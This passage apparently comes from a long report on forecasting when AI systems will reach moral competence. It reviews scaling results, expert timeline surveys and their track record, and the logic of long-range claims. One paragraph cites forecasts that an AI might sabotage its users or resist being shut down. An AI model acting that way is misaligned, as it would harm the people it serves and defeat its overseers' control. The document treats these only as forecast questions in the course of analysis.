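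Reasoning training changes the curve more than any of this. In Takemoto's fullest equation, reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, as much as a 20-fold increase in size would. The reduction shrinks to about 9% at 100 billion parameters and disappears at around 550 billion. Takemoto suggests that very large models may already have much of what reasoning adds.

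Reasoning models start closer to people but improve more slowly with size. Their exponent in this equation is about 0.06, compared with 0.12 for standard models. At that rate, a model must be about 60,000 times larger to halve its distance from people, and the date becomes 2037 or 2054. The estimated difference between the two exponents is imprecise, but these dates are arguably more relevant because most leading models now reason before answering.

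### Why size is a poor clock

Every date so far is based on the assumption that progress comes from building larger models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disputes this for capability in general. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, including some among the most capable in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* quotes another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the models took to train.

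Better algorithms could move the date for moral competence in either direction. If they improve moral judgement as they have improved mathematical ability, dates forecast from model size are too late. If they don't, and developers rely on them instead of building larger models, model size will grow slowly and those dates are too early.

Takemoto's results give slight support to the second possibility. Adding a model's release date did not improve an equation that already included size, so newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to look for progress. Reasoning, which is also an algorithmic improvement, did help.

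Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, the same change makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one with 100,000 times the computation. A forecaster who corrects for algorithms by treating each year's improvements as if they multiplied the size of every model by a fixed amount can therefore go wrong.

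Pretraining loss is a better basis for forecasting than model size in one respect, since it falls when developers find better ways to pretrain a model of the same size. But it doesn't reflect what they add in post-training. In figures Kaplan published, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A forecast of moral competence based on loss would also leave out the effects of post-training.

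Trends in loss can also break without warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. Someone who extended the old trend in January 2026, the month of Takemoto's paper, would have predicted that a fall would take about seven years when it takes about one year at the new rate.

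Another option is to forecast general capability first and then predict the moral score from it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested such two-step methods on other benchmarks, along with methods that predict scores directly from computation or release date. General capability has not risen steadily either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

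The latest acceleration may not extend to moral judgement. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. But METR cautioned that the gain might be limited to "well-specified tasks" that software can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Moral decisions, such as whether to report one's brother to the police, are not tasks of that kind.

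### A test on which size did not help

The two-step method works only if moral scores rise with general capability. They did not on *MoReBench*, the test that grades written moral reasoning against experts' rubrics. Chiu and colleagues compared the moral scores of 14 reasoning models with their scores in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The strongest accounts for about 6% of the variation in moral scores.

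On *MoReBench*, larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest model scored highest in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, and the mid-size model scored highest in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. These scores show no upward trend with size, so a forecaster could not use them to calculate a date from model size.

Length explains part of the conflict with Takemoto, since longer texts tend to score higher on rubrics. Chiu and colleagues graded thinking traces, and they suggest that small models write out steps that large models carry out internally. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came top in four of the five families, all but Gemini 2.5. The adjustment is crude because it divides the score by the length. A model that makes half as many good points in a quarter of the space gets double the score. The result still suggests that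 the apparent advantage of small models came mostly from their longer traces.

Even if moral reasoning followed Takemoto's formula exactly, comparisons within a model family could easily miss the effect of size. Takemoto's largest model was about 3,700 times the size of the smallest, while the two GPT-oss models that Chiu and colleagues compared have 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the two Qwen3 models have 30 and 235 billion. By Takemoto's formula, an eightfold difference in size changes the distance by only 19%, which is less than the ordinary scatter between models. Fourteen models are also too few to rule out a link with general capability, because a measured correlation of 0.216 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.67.

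The tests also measure different things. The Moral Machine forces a choice and measures priorities, while *MoReBench* mostly gives credit for identifying considerations and explaining how they fit together. Knowing that age and legality both matter is easier than giving each the weight that people give it. Zhu and Lazar found that even very small models can list most of what experts think important, so larger models may have little room to improve on that.

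A single test can show both patterns. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about the greater good. On statements about personal sacrifice, such as giving away money one doesn't really need, people in an earlier survey scored 3.65 on average. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 5.49, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.01, much closer to the survey average.

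The average person scored 3.31 on other statements, which were about harming innocent people to save more lives. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest to that average at 3.22. GPT-4 scored 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.53, although both are almost certainly far larger. They may have learned in post-training to reject anything that sounds like an endorsement of killing, and it isn't obvious that this makes them less competent.

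A forecaster who had measured only attitudes to sacrifice might have projected a date when models would match human opinion, but on attitudes to harm, some of the largest models were furthest from the public. Anyone who uses the Moral Machine curve to date moral competence therefore has to explain why choices about runaway cars are a better guide to it than attitudes to sacrifice or harm.

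## Expert predictions and their record

When one moral score rises with model size and another does not, a forecaster may turn to experts, who can consider information that the trends leave out, such as research a company is planning or a method a laboratory has just abandoned. Lazar's change of mind about machine ethics suggests that experts may not foresee even the next few years of their own field, but Lazar is only one person. Experts have made many more predictions about human-level AI in general, and some are old enough to check.

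### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human cognitive performance. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the stated year if the predictor gave it a 50% probability. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could describe a range or a deadline.

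The predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven of the dates were later than 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions (about 36%) were for human-level AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One cynical explanation is that a date in that range makes the predictor's work seem important but can't be proved wrong until late in their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the idea.

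They expected poor accuracy mostly because of research on when experts perform well. Experts do better at tasks that repeat, that they can break into parts, and above all where they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain sees the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Somebody who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years to learn whether that one prediction was right.

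They also distinguished grind, meaning a lot of ordinary work, from insight. People estimate the release dates of video games reasonably well, even though making a game takes some creativity. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dated from 1859 and was still unproved in 2012. Predicting AI was even harder if it depended on insights, because nobody could say what those insights were.

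Experts get even worse feedback on their predictions about moral competence. Anyone who predicted human-level AI by 2000 eventually learned they were wrong, but a prediction of moral competence by 2025 still can't be scored because specialists disagree about whether it has arrived. Experts could do better by predicting specific abilities separately, such as whether a model will identify the relevant considerations in a new case as well as a nurse does.

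### The mislabelled column

The 2012 paper also compared 62 predictions by supposed experts with 33 by supposed non-experts and reported that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The spreadsheet recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but not who was an expert. Sixty-two predictions were labeled "expert authority", which apparently meant that they relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either the predictor's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people were in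 both groups.

So the comparison gives no evidence on whether experts predict better than anyone else. Armstrong counted the predictions again using four more sensible groups. One group was researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
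| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

These groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more, or because people who think AGI is a century away rarely choose to work on it. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a 2015 review by AI Impacts, estimated that this self-selection could move a group's median predicted date by around two decades.

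The rest of the 2012 paper mostly holds up. The predictions still disagree by decades, and the argument about feedback never depended on the spreadsheet. The cluster at 16 to 25 years still contains 34 of the 95 predictions, however they are divided, but its cause is less clear. Predictions made over sixty years can't all have been right that AI was twenty years away, but AI Impacts found little evidence that a bias towards that particular distance caused the cluster.

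Some of the disagreement came from experts answering different questions. When an interviewer asked about AI "roughly as good as humans", the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, changed the question to when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. Experts would probably interpret "morally competent" in even more ways, because people disagree about morality as well as about machines.

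### What surveys find now

Published predictions overrepresent people who enjoy making them. A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone in a defined group the same question. AI Impacts, a research group, has run four such surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest one. The surveys define human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance of reaching it.

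| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The date barely changed over six years, then moved 12 years closer in about one year, during which ChatGPT was released. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes some limits of the latest round. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a response, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later.

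The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every *occupation* by 2098, which is 56 years later than the date they gave for every *task*. The two dates should be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation. AI Impacts does not know why they aren't. Perhaps people think of isolated pieces of work when asked about tasks, but of nurses and judges when asked about occupations. If so, researchers might also give very different dates for "analysing medical dilemmas" and "doing the job of a hospital ethicist".

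The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's results from April and May 2026, when the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

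These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's opinion, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall, so the overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel also forecast AGI only indirectly, by predicting whether most panellists would agree that it existed. This is a sensible way to settle a question that has no clear test, but the results are easy to misread. A panellist who expects a fifth of the panel to choose a scenario does not necessarily think the scenario has a 20% chance of happening. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, describe how the institute revised an early report because of an error over a question with similar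 framing.

The current medians fall in the old cluster. The researchers' date of 2042 was 18 years ahead when they gave it, and the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years ahead. This may be a coincidence, since the median in the AI Impacts surveys was 45 years ahead in 2016 and may be passing through the cluster as it falls. But it is a reason not to treat agreement between surveys as strong confirmation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

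### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasoning and discussed it in teams. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To count as advanced AI, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it, and also do well at general knowledge, programming and an old Atari game.

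As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%, although only nine specialists answered this question. Some forecasts were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

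Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
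| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did each time, but never as much as 50%. Their advantage may have come from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, rather than from knowing more about AI. That tendency would also explain why experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

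Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. This is a problem for forecasting moral competence because there is no agreed trend to extend. Without one, the median forecast of a large group is probably better than one expert's opinion.

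A forecaster also cannot simply adopt the long-term views of the people with the best short-term record. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. Within AI, benchmark results may eventually be more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so the scores provide some test of the two groups' views. It also describes a benchmark on which forecasters as a whole overestimated progress.

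That was an exception, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd, who is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

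The largest error concerned mathematical research. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Some experts had expected such a result well before 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

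The worst misses were on benchmarks and in mathematics, where answers are much easier to check than moral judgements. It is therefore risky to correct for them by making every expert date for AI earlier, including any date for moral competence. In 2015, AI Impacts expected predictions to be too early rather than too late.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. That month, Buntz also quoted him in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* as saying that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Such systems would then do the research that produces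 their successors.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts concern different events, matching experts and automating all work, so they are not direct opposites. If "every field" includes ethics, Patel's forecast implies that AI will analyse moral problems as well as the best moral philosophers by 2030, but it gives little indication of how AI will behave. Full automation would put machines in jobs such as nursing, where conduct matters a great deal, but employers might accept machines that perform well enough without being morally competent.

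Others are more alarmed than Patel. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. The most influential new evidence was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce the estimate, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it considered proprietary. Inside knowledge is a good reason to consult experts, but outsiders can't check whether it supports the conclusion here.

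Expert predictions also shift back and forth over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A survey taken in mid-2025 might therefore have found later dates than one taken a year before or after, so anyone using a survey should check when it was taken.

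### Substitutes for a direct question

None of these dates is for moral competence. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects 123 predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, has no question about it either. Several existing questions are similar enough to be tempting substitutes.

Metaculus' *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* (2020) concerns part of analytical competence. Its 67 forecasters gave a median date of March 2026, with half of the probability between April 2025 and May 2028 and 14% after the start of 2030. A machine that beat people at such tasks could presumably follow how premises support a conclusion, for example that "she promised, so she should go" assumes that people should keep their promises. This would help it reason about a moral case, but it would not show that the machine notices which facts matter or weighs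 them sensibly. Nor would it show that the machine is honest, since dishonest people can also be very good at following arguments.

As of June 2026, AI Digest also listed a 63% chance that AI would write an article accepted by a prestigious philosophy journal by December. Acceptance would show that specialist referees found the work original and well argued, which is a higher standard than pleasing the public. But the article could be on a topic unrelated to ethics, such as logic. Even an article on ethics would show only that AI had produced one good moral analysis, perhaps after many failed attempts and with a person choosing the best. A rejection would not show much either, because good journals reject many competent papers by people.

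Other entries on the same list concern conduct. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 16% chance that Claude would sabotage its users by January, and a 40% chance that an AI system would resist being shut down. Sabotage would usually be strong evidence against practical competence, but its absence would be only weak evidence of competence, because a system can refrain from sabotage without caring about its users.

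Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) reports a survey that Pew and Elon University ran in the summer of 2020. They asked technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists whether, by 2030, most AI systems that organisations use would employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. Of the 602 people who took part, 68% chose no and 32% chose yes. Pew did not select them at random, and it warns that the results represent only their own opinions.

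Most of the respondents' worries were about people. They expected companies to pursue profit and governments to pursue control, and they doubted that anyone would agree on what ethical AI was. A respondent who was certain that machines would be morally competent by 2025 could still have chosen no, expecting companies to use them to sell things, and one who thought machines would never understand morality could have chosen yes, expecting laws to force designers to build in safeguards. The result therefore helps predict whether organisations will want moral machines, but it hardly helps predict whether anyone will be able to build them.

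A few written answers addressed the subject more directly. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future expected designers to put ethical systems into AI that deals directly with people, but mainly for clear-cut situations. Cascio thought the important dilemmas were those where the right behaviour depends on circumstances, such as whether a care system should lie to a patient with memory loss instead of repeatedly telling them that their spouse has died. The economist Marcel Fafchamps argued that AI contains ethical principles whether or not people realise it, so the real issue is which ones. If Fafchamps is right, part of Pew's condition was already met in 2020.

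In 2026, 58.3% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. An AI system could do this by finding relevant facts and leaving the moral judgement entirely to its user.

Forecasters can now ask an AI system when AI could acquire moral competence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, at a fraction of the cost of hiring a team of superforecasters. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, a type that would include "If AGI arrives by 2035, will it be morally competent by 2040?" They have probably improved since, but nobody can yet score their answers to that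 question, and they have had no more feedback on it than human experts have.

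## How much confidence a long-range claim can bear

Experts have a poor record of predicting when AI will advance, but some claims about the future of machine morality don't depend on a date. "Machines will be moral one day" might mean that morally competent machines are possible, that they will arrive eventually, or that they will arrive within some period the speaker has in mind. Good evidence for one of these claims can give almost no support to another.

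### Possible, eventual and dated arrival

A consistent forecaster thinks a morally competent machine is at least as likely to arrive eventually as to arrive by a given date, such as 2035, and at least as likely to be possible as to arrive eventually. This is because any machine that arrives by 2035 has also arrived eventually, and only a possible machine can arrive.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about each of the three claims separately. The questions were about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, so the answers are not forecasts of moral competence. But they show how much confidence can drop from one claim to the next.

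| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% |
| Created at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey said that even if a digital mind is possible, people might not create one because a catastrophe might come first, governments might forbid it, or people might not want the obligations that would come with it. The median AI research or policy expert gave a 50% chance of a digital mind by 2040, the median philosopher or other academic 35%, and the median professional forecaster 15%, though only seven forecasters took part. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

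An argument that machines could be morally competent can be convincing without indicating when they will be. For example, human beings are physical systems, and they are morally competent. If moral competence depends on how a brain works and not on what it is made of, a machine that worked the same way would be competent too. This argument was just as good in 1850, when calculating machines were mechanical. Someone who accepts it might reasonably be 95% confident that such a machine is possible and still be unable to choose between 2035 and 2135 as the date it arrives.

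### What "eventually" commits a forecaster to

"Machines will eventually be morally competent" means that there is some future date on which they are. A single machine that everyone accepted as competent would confirm the claim, but no failure could refute it, because "eventually", like Moor's "someday", sets no deadline. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper rejected verifiability as the mark of science partly because it would make existential statements such as "unicorns exist" scientific. Finding one unicorn would verify that statement, but refuting it would require looking everywhere, just as refuting the claim about machines would require waiting for every future date.

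One morally competent machine could refute the claim that machines will never be morally competent, but no amount of waiting could confirm it. Only a claim that specifies a date can be either confirmed or refuted.

The passage of time can still count against a claim that something will happen eventually, but only if the forecaster has also given probabilities for particular dates. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimates were a 50% chance that a digital mind would be created by 2050 and a 73% chance that one would ever be created. If one person held both views and somehow knew in 2050 that nobody had created a digital mind, their estimate that one would ever arrive should fall from 73% to 46%, because 23 of the 50 percentage points they had given to there being none by 2050 were for creation at a later date.

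Checking a forecast requires reliable data as well as a date. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone can check that this was slightly too high, because the actual population was about 6.1 billion. But Open Philanthropy also points out that the information needed to check a forecast may be private or untrustworthy, or that nobody may still be measuring it reliably when the date arrives. A forecast about a company's internal honesty test could have all of these problems.

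### The technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar proposes the "technological horizon" as a limit on which futures are worth analysing in detail. It is the boundary of the possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from what we know now about AI and about our social, political and economic structures. A future falls within it if its AI is a plausible extension of today's and its society is still recognisable. If either could be anything at all, we would have too few facts to choose between the possibilities.

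A future can be within the horizon without being likely. Lazar describes three futures for AI agents: they stay too unreliable for most work for years, they do nearly everything a competent computer user can, or they surpass people at everything. All three are within the horizon, although at most one can be true in any given year.

Lazar defends this kind of analysis against several objections, including that discussing powerful future AI helps companies market it and distracts from the harm AI does now. Lazar replies that claims about what would follow if AI gained some ability can't plausibly add to the hype, and that only evidence can settle whether concern for future harms reduces concern for present ones. The first reply is a little hasty, because readers often forget that such claims are conditional.

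Other critics object that forecasters infer a technology's effects from its internal properties and ignore what people will do with it. Some early writers about the internet, for example, thought it would trap people in echo chambers simply because it could. Lazar proposes identifying features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely under existing institutions, rather than predicting the overall outcome.

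Lazar accepts that people predict complex social events badly, but argues that society can't always wait, because some harms may come before anyone has a remedy. Researchers warned early that machine-learning systems would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar thinks the harm has been smaller than they feared partly because of their warnings. A forecast that AI agents will behave badly in 2030 could also lead developers to prevent that behavior, in which case the forecaster would score poorly even though the forecast was very useful.

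A weakness of the horizon is that people can be wrong about where it is, just as they can be wrong about dates. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought ethical judgement would require artificial general intelligence. Within months, systems that extended already existing language models changed Lazar's mind. This future had therefore been within the horizon while well-informed people thought it was far beyond.

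### Which standards are within the horizon

Lazar ends the essay by asking whether AI that would transform society will arise from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will still look more or less the same when it does. The same two questions can help to place each standard of moral competence.

Analytical competence in single written cases is clearly achievable within the forecast period, since current models very probably have much of it already. Coherent judgement across many cases is probably achievable too, because researchers can already measure coherence and have a testable idea of why models lack it.

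We can forecast practical competence for familiar kinds of work, but only barely for open settings. The systems will probably resemble today's, but Lazar expects more capable agents to face so many different situations that no list of rules could cover them. The world around them may also change if agents come to deal mostly with one another, at speeds no person can follow. We know roughly what honest conduct requires of a hospital clerk, but it is harder to say what it would require of an agent that negotiates thousands of drug orders a second with other agents.

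How far off full moral agency is depends on the philosophical question of what it takes to deserve blame. If it takes only the ability to respond to moral reasons, full agency is about as close as practical competence. If it takes consciousness, for which there is no agreed test, we can't currently forecast when AI systems could acquire full agency.

### Forecasts that people could check after 25 years

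In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

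Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than other highly educated forecasters did. The specialists' average Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.034, while the others' was 0.057. In forecasts covering 25 years, the specialists gave Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% and 72% of acquiring nuclear weapons, while the others gave them 51% and 52%. Both countries later tested nuclear weapons. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092.

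Accuracy also fell much more over time for forecasts about borders than for forecasts about proliferation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a later reply to commentators, measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Proliferation specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

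The reply adopts the commentator Treisman's explanation that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. Expertise then helps if the regularities are not obvious to everyone. For example, a country that wants a nuclear bomb needs identifiable materials, skills and motives, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

Forecasting practical moral competence seems closer to forecasting border changes than to forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. Physics determines what a bomb requires, but nobody has a comparable list of requirements for good conduct. The specialists who forecast nuclear proliferation could also compare 21 candidate countries in each round, while there is no set of earlier machines that became morally competent. A forecaster can still ask some similar questions about AI, such as whether a developer has a method that works and whether it wants to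 use it.

There are other reasons not to expect the same success with AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and AI changes quickly. The period was also fairly calm. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on that question, because they had given war a lower probability.

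The study also tested whether people's forecasts for different periods fitted together. If an event has the same probability f in each period, its probability over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

An event with a constant 10% chance of happening every five years has about a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implies. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI. Still, someone who gives practical competence a 10% chance by the end of 2031 and only 15% by the end of 2051 should have a reason to expect progress to slow.

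### Two forecasters who disagree about words

Ruth and Omar are imaginary forecasters who agree completely about what machines will be able to do by the end of 2035. They disagree about what "morally competent" means, so they give the three standards different weights. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Standard | Probability by 2035 | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical competence | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
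| Practical competence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Full moral agency | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Ruth's total is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Omar's weights give about 0.40. If asked only whether AI will be morally competent by 2035, they seem to disagree by 26 percentage points. No experiment on a machine could reduce that gap, because they already expect the same results from every experiment.

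Two forecasters can also have a real disagreement and still give the same number. Lena uses Ruth's weights but gives the three standards probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.025. Her total is 0.40, the same as Omar's, although she is much more pessimistic than he is about every standard.

Suppose that by the end of 2035 AI systems have analytical and practical competence but are not full moral agents. If each standard is scored separately, Ruth and Omar both get Brier scores of 0.0004, 0.25 and 0.01, which average about 0.09. Lena averages about 0.27, which shows that she was wrong about machines.

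Scoring the totals gives a very different result. If a judge rules that these systems count as morally competent, Ruth scores 0.12 and Omar 0.36. If the judge rules that they don't, Ruth scores 0.44 and Omar 0.16. Lena ties with Omar in both cases. The winner is whoever guessed how the judge would define "morally competent".

Naming in advance who will judge a forecast at least guarantees an answer. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. But both groups had to predict how Bostrom would use the term as well as what AI would do.

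The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Ruth believes practical competence has a 50% chance, so she will score 0.25 if she says so. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.41.

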